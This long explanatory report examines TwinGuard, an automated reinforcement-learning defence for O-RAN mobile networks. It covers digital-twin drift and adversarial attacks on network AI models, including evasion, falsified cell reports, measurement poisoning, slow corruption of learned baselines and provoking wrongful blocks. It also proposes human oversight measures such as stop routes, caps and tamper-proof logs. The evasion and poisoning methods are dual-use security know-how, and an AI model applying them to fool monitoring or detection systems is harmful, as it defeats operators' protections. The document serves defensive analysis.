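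A digital twin can differ from the real network because its data is out of date or because its model of how the network behaves is wrong. Faster updates fix only the first problem, since the model can be wrong even when the data is current.

### Where the errors come from

Late telemetry can make an agent miss an attack or respond to one that isn't happening. In the earlier queue example, the controller receives about 40 requests per 100 milliseconds in normal traffic and 130 during the flood. If its reports stop for two seconds and a flood begins in that gap, a twin that keeps showing the last value will show 40 throughout. If three normal reports arrive late and all at once, a twin that adds up whatever it received in the latest interval will show 120, and the agent may block honest users. The twin has to mark old data as unknown to prevent the first error, and time stamps prevent the second.

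Radio conditions are hard to copy even with perfect telemetry. *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (Tran, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes twins that calculate signals from three-dimensional maps, including building outlines and materials. Such a map may lack a new office block or a row of parked lorries. Signal strength can also change sharply over half a wavelength, about 4 centimetres at 3.5 gigahertz, a common 5G frequency. A train at 144 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about a millisecond.

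Simulators also leave things out to save effort. *MORPH* (2026), a paper on sharing out radio capacity, says they commonly omit retransmissions of damaged data, the load from control messages and processing delays, and that agents trained without these do poorly on real networks. The omissions matter especially for a defence against flooding. If control messages add no load in the twin, a flood does no damage there and the agent has no reason to stop it. If no messages are lost, nearly every handover succeeds, and the agent may later mistake the ordinary failures of live radio for an attack. *Tiny-Twin* (2026) adds that unrealistic radio conditions distort a twin's delays and data rates, which makes it less accurate for evaluating AI control.

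New equipment can look like an attack. If an operator switches on a cell before adding it to the twin, phones report a cell that the twin does not contain, just as they would with a fake base station. An agent that ignored those reports would keep passengers on a fading signal until their calls dropped. Replacing one maker's base station with another's can cause a less obvious problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the O-RAN measurement standard fixes how base stations encode their reports but lets each maker decide how to calculate the figures. If the old software counted every handover attempt and the new software counts only completed handovers, a flood of fake requests might barely raise the count.

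When a stadium empties, the network can have far more handovers than a twin trained only on ordinary Saturdays predicted, and the agent may block them. If the twin then adopts the crowd's level as normal, an attack that floods the network with as many handovers an hour later may not stand out.

### OpenTwin's answer

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenTwin to decide when an xApp can rely on its twin. Their example is an xApp that saves energy by putting cells to sleep, where a wrong prediction could leave people with poor service. The system works in four steps:

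1. It estimates the network's settings from measurements and starts a simulator with them.
2. It keeps correcting the simulator's output as new measurements arrive.
3. A drift detector monitors the remaining difference. If this grows too large, OpenTwin estimates the settings again and restarts the simulator.
4. Before an xApp acts, a gate checks the twin's range of likely outcomes against the operator's limits. The range is the twin's prediction plus or minus a margin based on its earlier errors.

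In one test, the margin was 11% and the data rate had to be at least 30 megabits per second. A predicted rate of 40 would pass because its range starts at about 36, but 33 would fail because its range starts at about 29.

The team ran this test on radio hardware, with a base station and a modem connected by cable through a device that weakens the signal by a chosen amount. The gate approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the researchers bypassed the gate, the data rate fell below the limit at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35. The refusal at 35 decibels was therefore unnecessary, but the gate approved no unsafe reductions.

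Another experiment compared the twin with a network that shared none of its code. The network ran OpenAirInterface software over a simulated radio link, in 20 runs of ten minutes each.

| Measurement | Average error with steady traffic (12 runs) | Average error when traffic changed (8 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active phones | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Share of radio capacity in use | 1.5% | 20.3% |
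| Amount of radio capacity used | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Volume of users' data | 4.9% | 19.1% |

The results in the right-hand column vary widely, partly because one run left a cell idle, and even a tiny difference from a near-zero value is a huge percentage error. Still, the errors grew when conditions changed, which is when an accurate twin matters most for defence. These four measurements were also the only ones available from both programs, and none of them is a count of handovers or subscriptions.

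The network reported once a second. The detector raised an alarm one report after five of the eight planned traffic changes began, and also caught an accidental failure of a traffic generator. Of the other three changes, one happened while OpenTwin was already resynchronising, and the continuous corrections absorbed the other two. Each restart took nine more reports, so the twin was degraded for 16% to 19% of the time. That may be acceptable for saving energy, but an attack that fills a base station in a third of a second would be over before the first report.

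The gate's caution also leads it to reject many safe actions. With its error budget set at 30%, 92.3% of the actions it approved were safe, but it approved only 47% of those that would have been safe. It did distinguish between policies, approving 26.5% of the proposals from a safe policy and 1.9% of those from a deliberately unsafe one. A defence would need a different balance between caution and approval, because refusing a harmless energy-saving step wastes some electricity, whereas refusing a necessary block lets a flood attack continue.

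Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues also used the name OpenTwin for a simpler design, which matched signal quality with about 96% accuracy. The "real-world" measurements in that comparison came from a simulation, so the figure is not directly comparable with the testbed results.

### When "success" changes nothing

The false success messages on Zhang and colleagues' test network came from OpenAirInterface, which Surrey also used. In the release Zhang's team evaluated, the base station confirmed E2 control commands without passing them to the functions that carry them out, such as the scheduler, which divides radio capacity among phones. The team therefore checked the scheduler itself instead of relying on the reply. A second base station, running srsRAN software, did allocate exactly the share of capacity that each command specified.

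The reverse error also occurred when the controller and a base station used different versions of the E2 protocol. The controller read a confirmation as a refusal, although the base station had obeyed. A defence that misread the reply this way might impose a second, harsher block on users it had already cut off. This was one of seven compatibility faults, five of which cannot appear when the same developers write both the controller and the software at the other end of the link.

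The University of Surrey describes the attacks in its tests as "neutralised". The blocks may still have worked even though its second environment combined OpenAirInterface with FlexRIC, because the team may have used another release or added its own code. The controller can also block an xApp's subscriptions without sending a command to a base station. Giustini and colleagues used OpenAirInterface and FlexRIC too, and their base stations did reject the attacker's requests. But a success message would not be enough to show that an attack was neutralised.

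Researchers can easily collect better evidence of whether a block worked if the attacker keeps sending after it. In a handover flood, they can count the fake requests that the base stations still process. If the attacker stops when the block starts, a useless block looks the same as a working one. The twin is also poor evidence, because if its software assumes that every acknowledged command worked, it will show normal traffic while the flood continues, and the agent will have no reason to try anything else.

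### Measuring drift and correcting it

A simple way to measure drift is to compare each of the twin's predictions with the next measurement:

error = |prediction − measurement| ÷ measurement

Single errors jump around, so it helps to smooth them:

drift score = 0.3 × new error + 0.7 × previous drift score

As an illustration, suppose the system resynchronises when the score passes 15%. A new train timetable raises handovers in a cell from 40 to 60 per interval, while the twin still predicts 40. The error is 33%, so the score rises from zero to 10% after the first report and 17% after the second, which triggers a resynchronisation. If the first report had been a fluke and the second had matched the twin's prediction, the score would have fallen to 7%. A weight above 0.3 would make the system react sooner, but also more often to random variation. This method is a simplified form of the one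 in the earlier OpenTwin design.

An average error over many measurements can hide a large error in the one that matters. If a twin is exact on 19 measurements and 100% wrong on handovers, its average error is only 5%. A defence against handover flooding would therefore need a separate error threshold for handovers, or at least to give them more weight in the average.

Correcting drift is harder for a security system than for an energy saver, because an attack also makes the network differ from the prediction. A system that automatically adapted to every large difference could learn to treat a flood attack as normal traffic, but it would block the stadium crowd if it treated all such differences as attacks. One solution is to update the twin's record of current traffic immediately but change its model of normal traffic only after checking other evidence, such as whether most of the phones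 complete their handovers.

Some difference between the twin and the real network will always remain. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to calibrate a twin with real measurements and then train AI to cope with the remaining differences. Bayesian learning accounts for uncertainty about the real environment during training instead of relying on a single version of the twin. Prediction-powered inference uses a small amount of real data to correct the results from a large amount of simulated data. For example, the twin might predict that an agent will block 2% of honest phones. If the prediction for a smaller set of real cases is also 2% but the true figure is 5%, the method adds the missing 3 percentage points, so the training no longer rewards the agent for a low blocking rate that occurs only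 in the twin.

### The cost of keeping up

Frequent measurements use up the network's own capacity. The controller in the earlier example is responsible for 100,000 phones. If each phone sends a 100-byte report every second, the reports add up to 80 megabits per second, and at one report every 10 milliseconds they add up to 8 gigabits per second, before the twin has processed anything. *ST-NDT* (2026) lists energy as well as bandwidth among the resources that synchronisation uses.

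Collecting less data risks missing the attack. According to *Digital Twin--Driven Adaptive Wavelet Strategy for Efficient 6G Backbone Network Telemetry* (2026), an accurate twin needs data fine enough to capture both bursts that last milliseconds and patterns that last hours. Averaging hides the bursts. If reports arrive every 10 milliseconds, an average over ten reports reduces random variation considerably but lags 45 milliseconds behind the network.

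An operator can save capacity by choosing when to update the twin. *Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management* (2026) tests four patterns: updating on a fixed schedule, when a measurement crosses a threshold, after a listed event, or adaptively, using both a time interval and a threshold. A defence could combine them, updating at once when the operator installs a new cell or software version, or when requests jump. A slow schedule would still help distinguish a broken connection from a quiet network. The xApp in *AI Enabled KPM Granularity Control xApp for O-RAN Digital Twins* uses reinforcement learning to choose the update interval for each phone, and balanced accuracy against communication overhead better than fixed or hand-written strategies.

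Computing power is another limit. OpenTwin's correction step takes at most about 1.2 milliseconds with 20 measurements, which is fast enough for the near-real-time controller, but its full simulator is much slower. Simulating eight seconds of network time with 4 cells and 6 phones took about 123 seconds, and the time grows roughly with cells^1.19 × phones^0.95. By that formula, 32 cells and 48 phones would take about 86 times as long, or nearly three hours. A twin that updates every few milliseconds, as Surrey describes TwinGuard's, presumably just refreshes its measurements or uses a much lighter model.

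### How accurate is TwinGuard's twin?

The University of Surrey has not announced a figure for how closely TwinGuard's twin matches its network. The update rate shows how current the twin is, but a current twin can still include the wrong neighbouring cells or fail to model lost messages. A close match is also much easier to achieve with software networks like Surrey's, especially if the twin and the network share code or assumptions.

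Moving to live radio would probably affect the defence against the two attacks differently. E2 subscription flooding involves no radio measurements, so a defence that works on the virtual network has a fair chance of working on a live network running the same programs. Handover flooding depends directly on what phones measure. Their reports would fluctuate when vehicles pass, different phone models might report differently, and some legitimate handovers would fail. The agent would have to recognise an attack among variations that its training may not have included.

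Researchers can test this in stages, first over cables and then outdoors. In cabled tests, Zhang and colleagues replayed the same radio conditions five times, and each measurement agreed to within a median of 0.5%. Conditions on a street can't be repeated so precisely, so outdoor tests need many more runs to separate a defence's effect from chance. Surrey's planned tests with more cells won't show how well the twin works with real radio if those cells are simulated too.

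## What new ways in does an automated defence give an attacker?

A defence like TwinGuard gives an attacker more to tamper with than a fixed limit on subscriptions does. The attacker could try to exploit the measurements it depends on, its twin, its trained agent or the agent's power to block.

In March 2026, the month TwinGuard was announced, a summary on the news aggregator Ground News cited unnamed experts who warned that relying on automated models gives attackers additional routes into a network, so people need to stay in control. The summary appears to be a translation, and its original source is unknown. The warning does not come from the University of Surrey, whose press release does not discuss attacks on TwinGuard itself.

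An anonymous warning is weak evidence, but named sources share the concern. Telecompetitor's *AT&T and Ericsson flag AI/ML threats to mobile networks* describes a joint paper in which the two companies call AI a security tool, a target and a tool for attackers, and regard securing the AI as the first challenge. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* also lists adversarial attacks, which manipulate a model to make it fail, among the threats AI brings to network management.

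An attacker could disguise a flood so that the agent fails to detect it, falsify the measurements the agent receives, corrupt the data it learns from, or cause it to block legitimate users. Researchers have tested the first two attacks on other O-RAN systems.

### Disguising an attack

Evasion means changing an attack's appearance just enough for a model to classify it as normal. For example, a detector might add up ten measurements and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 10. If an attack scores 11.5, an attacker who can lower each measurement by 0.2 brings the total down to 9.5 and avoids the alarm, although no single measurement has changed much.

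If the detector gives the measurements different weights, w₁ to wₙ, and the attacker can change each one by at most ε, the total can shift by up to:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A model that reads many measurements can therefore be easier to fool with tiny changes. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many respond to small changes in their inputs enough like one that the same approach works.

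In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on two versions of an O-RAN xApp that classifies radio interference. Their attacks cut accuracy by up to 100% in the version that read images of the radio spectrum, and by up to 96.3% in the version that read numerical measurements, as TwinGuard presumably does.

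Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), at Intel, attacked an xApp that decides which cell each phone should use. This xApp is closer to TwinGuard because it also learned through reinforcement learning. According to the summary of this work in *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025), manipulated measurements reduced coverage by up to 50% and jamming reduced it by up to 25%. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote that demonstrations on practical O-RAN systems were still in their early stages.

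Both teams also tried to make the models more robust. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first one's probabilities, which can make the second model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Chiejina and colleagues found that distillation worked better within the near-real-time controller's time limits, with an accuracy of up to 98.3%.

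Later work has made these defences look less secure. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Khoja, 2026) used a commercial emulator and an O-RAN testbed to test an attack that requires no knowledge of a model's internal workings. The attack got past both adversarial training and distillation. The defences still made it harder, because it needed larger changes to the inputs, which may be easier for a separate check to detect.

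Khoja also compared two ways of choosing the changes. One calculates a new change for each input, and was slow enough that the xApp sometimes made a correct prediction first. The other uses a single change that works on many inputs, and was more effective. A fast defence may outpace the first method, but speed helps little against a change the attacker can prepare in advance.

Adversarial training also has drawbacks. A model can fit too closely to the attacks it was trained on and become worse at handling new ones, according to *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026), and the extra computation may be too much for some networks. *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that change over time instead.

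An attacker can also probe a model to find out what it tolerates. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* warns that someone with network access could copy a model by sending it many queries and using the answers. Finding a simple limit takes far fewer queries. If a defence blocks any source above a certain number of requests between 0 and 1,000, an attacker who tries 500 and keeps halving the remaining range will find the limit in about ten attempts. Whether this is practical depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. A blocked phone is cheap to replace, but an operator that catches a misbehaving xApp will probably not install it again.

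A flood is harder to disguise than interference because it has to stay large enough to do damage. In the earlier queue example, an attacker has to add more than 600 requests a second to the usual 400 to cause a lasting backlog. If the agent raises an alarm only when the total passes 1,100, the attacker can add 650 unnoticed and fill the buffer in a minute. With the threshold at 1,000 or lower, any flood big enough to cause a lasting backlog would set off the alarm. It therefore makes sense to keep a fixed limit, based on the controller's capacity, alongside any learned defence.

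Handover flooding is easier to disguise. An attacker who controls phones could let some of them complete their handovers, so that the flood looks more like a trainload of phones moving between cells. That would also weaken the simple rule of comparing the number of prepared handovers with the number of phones that arrive. But each completed handover requires a real phone near a real cell, which makes a large attack more expensive.

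### A cell that lies about itself

An attacker who can falsify measurements doesn't have to disguise the attack itself. Aizikovich and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev tested this with a dishonest cell. Operators increasingly share masts and base stations, and one may pay another for serving its customers. A dishonest operator could therefore earn more by attracting phones that would get better service elsewhere. Someone who tampered with a base station before delivery could attract phones in the same way, even in a network with only one operator.

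The attack targeted traffic steering, in which several xApps together decide which cell should serve a phone. One identifies phones with unusual service quality, another predicts the quality each phone would get from neighbouring cells, and a third moves the phone if a neighbour looks better. The dishonest cell altered its own reports to make the prediction too high. The attacker chose the false values by building a copy of the prediction model and testing changes on it, which requires knowing what method the network uses.

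The test network had six simulated cells and 50 moving phones, connected to the O-RAN Software Community's controller. Aizikovich and colleagues compared each attack with a run from the same starting conditions in which no cell sent false reports.

| | Average number of phones with honest reports | Average number of phones during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **One dishonest cell** | 4.27 | 10.61 |
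| Worst-affected honest cell | 14.34 | 8.21 |
| **Two dishonest cells, combined** | 13.53 | 25.04 |
| Worst-affected honest cell | 14.34 | 7.23 |

The single dishonest cell served about two and a half times as many phones as before. Aizikovich and colleagues call this 248.5% greater, but their figures show it was 248.5% of the normal number, an increase of 148.5%. Almost all the extra phones came from one neighbour. With two dishonest cells, half of all the phones ended up in those two cells.

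These results are counts of phones and do not show how much their service suffered. The network was small, and the outcome might depend on where the cells stood. Still, the experiment shows that a cell can influence a controller's decisions through its reports alone, without breaking into the controller or sending an unusual number of messages.

A security agent could be vulnerable in the same way. If a cell falsely reported only 40 of its 130 handover requests, a twin that relied on this report would show normal traffic. Comparing cells might expose the false report, because phones that leave one cell should arrive in another.

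Aizikovich and colleagues developed a detector called MARRS that uses context from other cells. For each cell, a neural network tries to reconstruct the latest measurements from compressed summaries of that cell and the rest of the mobile network. The model trained only on honest reports, so it should reconstruct these well and false ones badly. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

MARRS found all the false reports in the test. Its accuracy was 99.2%, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. Isolation forest, a standard method, also found all the false reports, but nearly half of its alarms were wrong.

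The published figures imply that about 18% of the test data was malicious and that MARRS wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest data. If only one report in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. Waiting for several suspicious results in a row eliminated the false alarms in the test, but MARRS then missed more attacks.

The attacker also designed the dishonest cell's reports to fool traffic steering, not MARRS. Aizikovich and colleagues do not report a test in which the attacker knew about MARRS and tried to fool it too. Given the attacks on distillation and adversarial training, such a test would be more informative about MARRS than a slightly higher accuracy score.

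### Poisoned measurements

An attacker can also alter accurate reports from base stations on their way to the controller. Researchers call this KPI poisoning, after the key performance indicators in the reports. Mohammad Shojafar and Chuan Heng Foh, two of TwinGuard's authors, took part in a 2024 study of the attack. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) summarise its main result in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*: falsifying even part of the reported data could disrupt several of the controller's tasks, some more severely than others.

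In the newer study, which Shojafar also co-wrote, Alimohammadi and colleagues turned the detector from that work into an xApp for FlexRIC. It uses an LSTM, the same type of neural network as Surrey's explainable detector, and examines ten consecutive records from each phone. The test network had three emulated base stations and 50 phones, and sent reports every second. The researchers intercepted some of these reports and multiplied their values by 1.2 to 1.5.

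| Factor | Falsified records detected | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

Detection does not improve steadily as the falsification gets larger, so the small differences between the rows probably mean little. Three other types of neural network also detected more than 97.9% of the falsified records.

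Fifty phones that each report once a second produce 4.32 million records a day. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag about 430 of those records. If the controller discards them, it loses one second of data about one phone each time, which should rarely matter.

It's less clear how well the detector would protect a system like TwinGuard. The attacker in the test inflated measurements, whereas someone hiding a flood would lower them. The records covered data rates, packets and radio capacity, but not the number of handovers or subscriptions. Alimohammadi and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector could miss slow, stealthy poisoning if its training data did not cover enough kinds of normal operation.

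### Corrupting what the defence learns

False measurements do longer-lasting damage if a defence learns from them. According to the University of Surrey, TwinGuard's agent works with a live virtual copy of the network, called a twin. False data in the twin could mislead the agent. A twin can differ from its network without any attacker, but an attacker can choose the direction of the error. ORAN-TWIN acknowledges that someone could attack a twin's data during collection.

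A simple calculation shows how gradual corruption could work. A system updates its idea of normal traffic like this:

new normal = 0.9 × old normal + 0.1 × current traffic

The system raises an alarm when traffic is more than 20% above normal. An attacker who keeps traffic 15% above normal never triggers the alarm but raises the normal level by 1.5% at each update. In the queue example, normal traffic starts at 400 requests a second. After 53 updates, the system would accept more than the 1,000 a second that the controller can handle. With hourly updates, this would take a little over two days.

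The attack fails if the operator also sets an upper limit that the system can't raise through learning. The attack takes longer if the system updates less often, but a new timetable or housing estate then causes false alarms for longer.

An attacker might instead corrupt the twin in which the agent trains. If the tampered twin showed that blocking a certain xApp always made service worse, the agent would learn not to block it. It would then make the wrong choice even if later measurements from the real network were accurate. This attack would be much harder than sending false radio signals, because it requires access to the developer's or operator's systems.

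Aizikovich and colleagues trained MARRS only on honest reports, and Alimohammadi and colleagues trained the LSTM on data to which they had added falsified records. Neither experiment included an attacker who secretly corrupted the training data, so the results may be too optimistic for a detector that keeps learning from live data after an attacker has arrived.

### Getting honest users blocked

If an automated defence can disconnect users, an attacker can try to make it disconnect legitimate ones by creating suspicious activity that triggers too broad a response.

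The earlier example assumed that the burst of handover requests came from either an attack or a full train, but an attacker could send fake requests just as the train arrives. Using the same invented numbers, with a penalty of 20 points for disconnecting the whole train, the agent loses 10 points if it allows everything and 20 if it blocks everything. Even if it correctly recognises the attack, blocking everything does twice as much damage as the flood. Limiting the requests loses 9 points, only one fewer than allowing them all.

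StormShield, the rule-based defence against signalling storms, sometimes blocked a legitimate phone because its signal resembled the attacker's. Giustini and colleagues did not cause these mistakes deliberately, but an attacker could try to do so by imitating a particular phone's signal strength and repeatedly sending requests. The block would then stay in place, keeping the phone offline even though the base station never filled up.

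An attacker who can alter messages between a base station and the controller might be able to cut off the whole base station. Operators can set Alimohammadi and colleagues' framework to block a base station when it detects that the station has sent a malicious message or a badly falsified measurement. If an attacker altered the message on the way, the framework would block a base station that had sent a genuine one, and the attacker would not need to make the falsification subtle.

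Alimohammadi and colleagues did not test blocking a base station, because that would have ended the message test within seconds. The framework instead discarded the malicious data and kept the base stations connected. Discarding data is also safer when it isn't clear who falsified it. Proper authentication and integrity checks on the link would help too.

If several xApps share an account or identity, an attacker could use one to send excessive requests and get the others blocked. A defence that counts requests per xApp needs a reliable way to tell them apart.

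Such attacks are less useful if a block affects few users, expires quickly and can be renewed only with new evidence. An operator could also limit how many phones the agent may disconnect on its own and leave larger disconnections to a person.

### Three checks around the controller

The framework by Alimohammadi and colleagues adds two more checks to the detector for falsified measurements. The first inspects messages from base stations for patterns of known attacks. The second, called attestation, verifies that nobody has modified an xApp while it runs. The controller sends the xApp a random number, and the xApp combines it with the contents of its memory to calculate a short code. If this code differs from the one the controller calculates from a trusted copy, someone has changed the program.

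| Check | Result | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming messages | Found all malicious messages, based on patterns from 100 known attacks | 0.13 milliseconds on average for a regular report |
| Falsified measurements | Detected 98.0% to 99.4% of falsified records | 7.1 milliseconds on average for 50 phones, 74.2 for 500 |
| Modified xApps | Detected every injection of code | About 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte |

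The perfect score for messages is less impressive because the inspector searched for the same patterns the team had inserted. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that an attacker could rewrite a message to avoid those patterns. The inspector also examines only messages from base stations, so it would miss the subscription requests that a malicious xApp sends in an E2 subscription flood.

Attestation is more relevant to that attack, but only if someone has hijacked an honest xApp. The team checked xApps every five seconds, so a hijacked one could flood the controller for almost five seconds before the next check. That might be soon enough for FlexRIC, which generally took 10 seconds or more to crash in Klement and colleagues' experiments. An xApp that was malicious from the start would pass every check, because the trusted copy would contain the same malicious code. Alimohammadi and colleagues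 add that a skilled attacker might keep the original program in memory for the check and run other code elsewhere.

Attestation is also harder for an agent that keeps learning after installation, because its stored values change legitimately and no longer match the trusted copy. Checking only the fixed program code would avoid this problem but miss any changes an attacker made to what the agent had learned.

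The message inspection and the measurement check also delay data, by an average of 77 milliseconds and a maximum of 79 with 500 phones. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider this acceptable because their xApps worked in one-second cycles, but it would leave a defence with a 100-millisecond limit only about 20 milliseconds for everything else. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of phones, so the same server would exceed that limit at about 650 phones. It would need around 15 seconds for the 100,000 phones in the earlier example of an operator's network.

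A faster neural network could reduce the delay. One that the team tried takes 0.05 milliseconds per record instead of 0.15, but it raises more false alarms. An operator could also divide the work among several servers. Alimohammadi and colleagues also suggest that the most time-sensitive xApps could bypass the check and read the raw measurements. An agent that has to stop a flood within a fraction of a second might well be one of these xApps, and it would then lose the protection.

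The team also measured the delay with a detector for an attack related to handover flooding. In this attack, a radio unit repeatedly switches off and on, and phones have to move to other cells each time. The detector still finished within each one-second cycle. The experiment measured only the delay, not whether false reports could have fooled the detector or whether the checks would have prevented that.

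### Using a twin to protect the model

A digital twin is a target, but it might also help to protect other AI models. ORAN-TWIN's *News & Videos* lists a 2025 paper by Soleymani, Eslamnejad, Shojafar and Tafazolli, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Machine Learning in Open RAN Using Digital Twin*. The list gives no results, so it doesn't show how well the method works or how much delay it adds.

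In principle, a twin could predict what a cell should report, given its neighbours and recent traffic, and treat a large difference between the prediction and the actual report as a sign of tampering. It could also test an xApp's decision before it is applied, as OpenTwin does. In the *Rogue Cell* experiment, a twin might have predicted that phones would get worse service after moving to the rogue cell.

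A twin that relies on the cell's false reports will make the same error as the xApp. To be useful, its prediction would need independent evidence, such as the phones' actual data rates after earlier handovers. A separate twin for this purpose would also add cost, and its errors would cause false alarms.

### Has anyone tried to fool TwinGuard?

In its announcement, the University of Surrey mentions no test in which someone falsified TwinGuard's measurements, corrupted its twin or tried to provoke it into blocking honest users. All the experiments in this section used other systems, so their success rates do not apply to TwinGuard. A reinforcement learning agent that blocks floods might be easier or harder to fool than an xApp that steers traffic.

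False reports from base stations would not hide E2 subscription flooding, one of the two attacks in Surrey's tests, because software on the controller can count the requests itself. To detect the other attack, handover flooding, the agent probably depends on reports from base stations and phones, and an attacker who can send fake handover signals already controls some of that information.

A useful experiment would let the attacker adapt. The researchers could give an attacking program a copy of the trained agent and have it search for the traffic that causes the most failed calls, either from the flood itself or from the agent's blocks. They could then repeat the search against a fixed limit and compare the damage. Surrey is well placed to do this because the 2025 framework and one of TwinGuard's two test environments both use FlexRIC.

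## What would an operator need before letting it act on a live network?

An engineer can't approve each block if a defence has to act within 100 milliseconds. Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and judging whether a burst of handovers is genuine takes much longer. A wrong block could cut off honest customers, perhaps during an emergency call. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what the software may do on its own and when a person has to step in. The University of Surrey doesn't describe any role for an operator's staff in its announcement of TwinGuard, so it is unclear how much of this the prototype supports.

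### Who decides, and when

People have the most control if they approve each action. This suits drastic steps that can wait a few minutes, such as removing an xApp that balances traffic across a city, but approval is too slow to stop a flood that fills a base station in a third of a second.

Under supervision, the software acts first and a person can stop it. The response is fast, but the supervisor may notice a mistake only after it has spread. If a faulty agent disconnected 50 phones every 100 milliseconds and the engineer on duty took 30 seconds to stop it, 15,000 phones would be offline. People also tend to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. Researchers at the University of Glasgow who study AI tools for cybersecurity say that trusting them too much is as real a problem as trusting them too little. Staff who distrust a tool may switch it off when they need it.

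The operator would also need a way to stop the agent, even during an attack. The stop signal has to reach the agent by a route that the flood does not block, and a simpler defence, such as a fixed limit on subscriptions, has to take over so that stopping a misbehaving agent does not leave the network unprotected.

People can also decide beforehand, without time pressure, how far the agent may go, and software enforces those limits immediately. The weakness is that people have to foresee the situations in which the limits will matter.

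An operator would probably combine these forms of control, depending on how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. One possible division looks like this:

| Action | Human control |
|---|---|
| Slow down an xApp's new subscriptions for 20 seconds | Limits set in advance |
| Ignore reports about a cell that is missing from the operator's list | Limits set in advance, with an alert to an engineer |
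| Block up to 20 phones in a cell for 10 seconds | Limits set in advance, with an engineer who can stop it |
| Remove an xApp, or stop all handovers in an area | Approval by an engineer |

### Limits on the agent

The most basic safeguard is a list of permitted actions. Software separate from the agent should check each command and reject any that isn't on the list. If the agent enforced its own limits, a training error or an attacker who tampered with it could remove them.

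The list can include exceptions for emergency calls. The network can usually identify ongoing emergency calls, so it could exempt them from every block. New requests are harder to exempt because a phone sends the purpose of its request before the network has verified the phone's identity, and an attacker could falsely claim an emergency. The operator might therefore reserve some capacity for emergency requests instead of letting all of them bypass the defence.

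To limit how many people a mistake can affect, the operator needs to cap both how many phones the agent can block at once and how many it can block over time. Suppose the agent may block up to 20 phones in a cell at once, for 10 seconds each. Running continuously, it could still make 172,800 blocks a day in that cell. A further limit of 100 blocks an hour would reduce this to 2,400, and an engineer could take over whenever the agent reached that hourly limit. These caps also limit the damage if an attacker provokes the agent into blocking honest users. However, 200 attacking phones would exceed a cap of 20, so the operator needs another response for large attacks, such as slightly slowing all new connections.

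Every block should also expire unless the agent finds new evidence to renew it. The base station or the controller should run the timer, because an agent that crashed after imposing a block could not lift it. Expiry doesn't undo all the harm, since a phone that reconnects after 10 seconds has still lost its call. If hundreds of blocks are due to expire together, the operator should release the phones in small groups to avoid a rush to reconnect like the one after AT&T's outage.

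The operator needs a log for later review that records the measurements the agent received, the state of the twin, the version of the model, the action the agent chose and whether the base station carried it out. The log should also include decisions not to act, so that reviewers can find attacks the agent missed. At 100 decisions a second and 1 kilobyte each, the log would grow by about 8.6 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. The agent should not be able to change old entries.

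### A trial without blocking

Before letting the agent block phones, the operator can run it on live measurements and record what it would have done, which engineers often call shadow mode. Unlike testing with real blocks, this keeps the phones connected. If a phone the agent would have blocked completes its handover and makes an ordinary call, the team can count that as a probable mistake.

If the operator saw no such mistakes in a 30-day trial that included unusual days, such as one with a football match, it could be 95% confident that they happen no more than about once every ten days.

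Shadow mode reveals much less about attacks, because there may not be any during the trial. The operator would have to launch them on a separate test network. Shadow mode also can't show how people react to being blocked, such as by repeatedly trying to connect. The next step would be to let the agent block phones in a few cells, with low caps and an engineer on duty, and to raise the caps only if the logs show no problems.

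### One false alarm from start to finish

Suppose a legitimate xApp that balances traffic across 500 base stations restarts after a software update. It requests all 500 of its subscriptions at once, which looks like the start of an E2 subscription flood. As in the earlier queue example, the controller can handle 600 requests a second on top of its normal traffic.

The agent may limit the xApp to 10 new subscriptions a second for 20 seconds, and may renew this limit once. It may not cancel existing subscriptions or remove the xApp.

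| Time | What happens | Subscriptions in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The xApp requests 500 subscriptions | 0 |
| 0.1 seconds | The agent imposes the limit and alerts an engineer | About 50 |
| 20 seconds | The agent renews the limit | About 250 |
| 30 seconds | The engineer recognises the restart and lifts the limit | About 350 |
| Just after 30 seconds | The controller sets up the rest | 500 |

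The false alarm left about 150 base stations without this xApp's traffic balancing for 30 seconds, which customers would probably not notice. Without the agent, the controller would have set up all 500 subscriptions in less than a second. If the agent had removed the xApp, all 500 base stations would have lost the traffic balancing until someone reinstalled the xApp.

The same limit would have worked against a real attack. A malicious xApp sending 900 requests a second would have got only 10 of them through, far below the controller's spare capacity, provided that refusing the rest takes the controller little processing. If no engineer responded, the agent's limit would lapse after 40 seconds, but a fixed maximum of, say, 600 subscriptions per xApp would still stop the flood.

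In the review afterwards, the team could tell the agent about planned restarts, but should not exempt them completely, because an attacker who knew the maintenance schedule could strike during a restart.

### Learning which settings are safe

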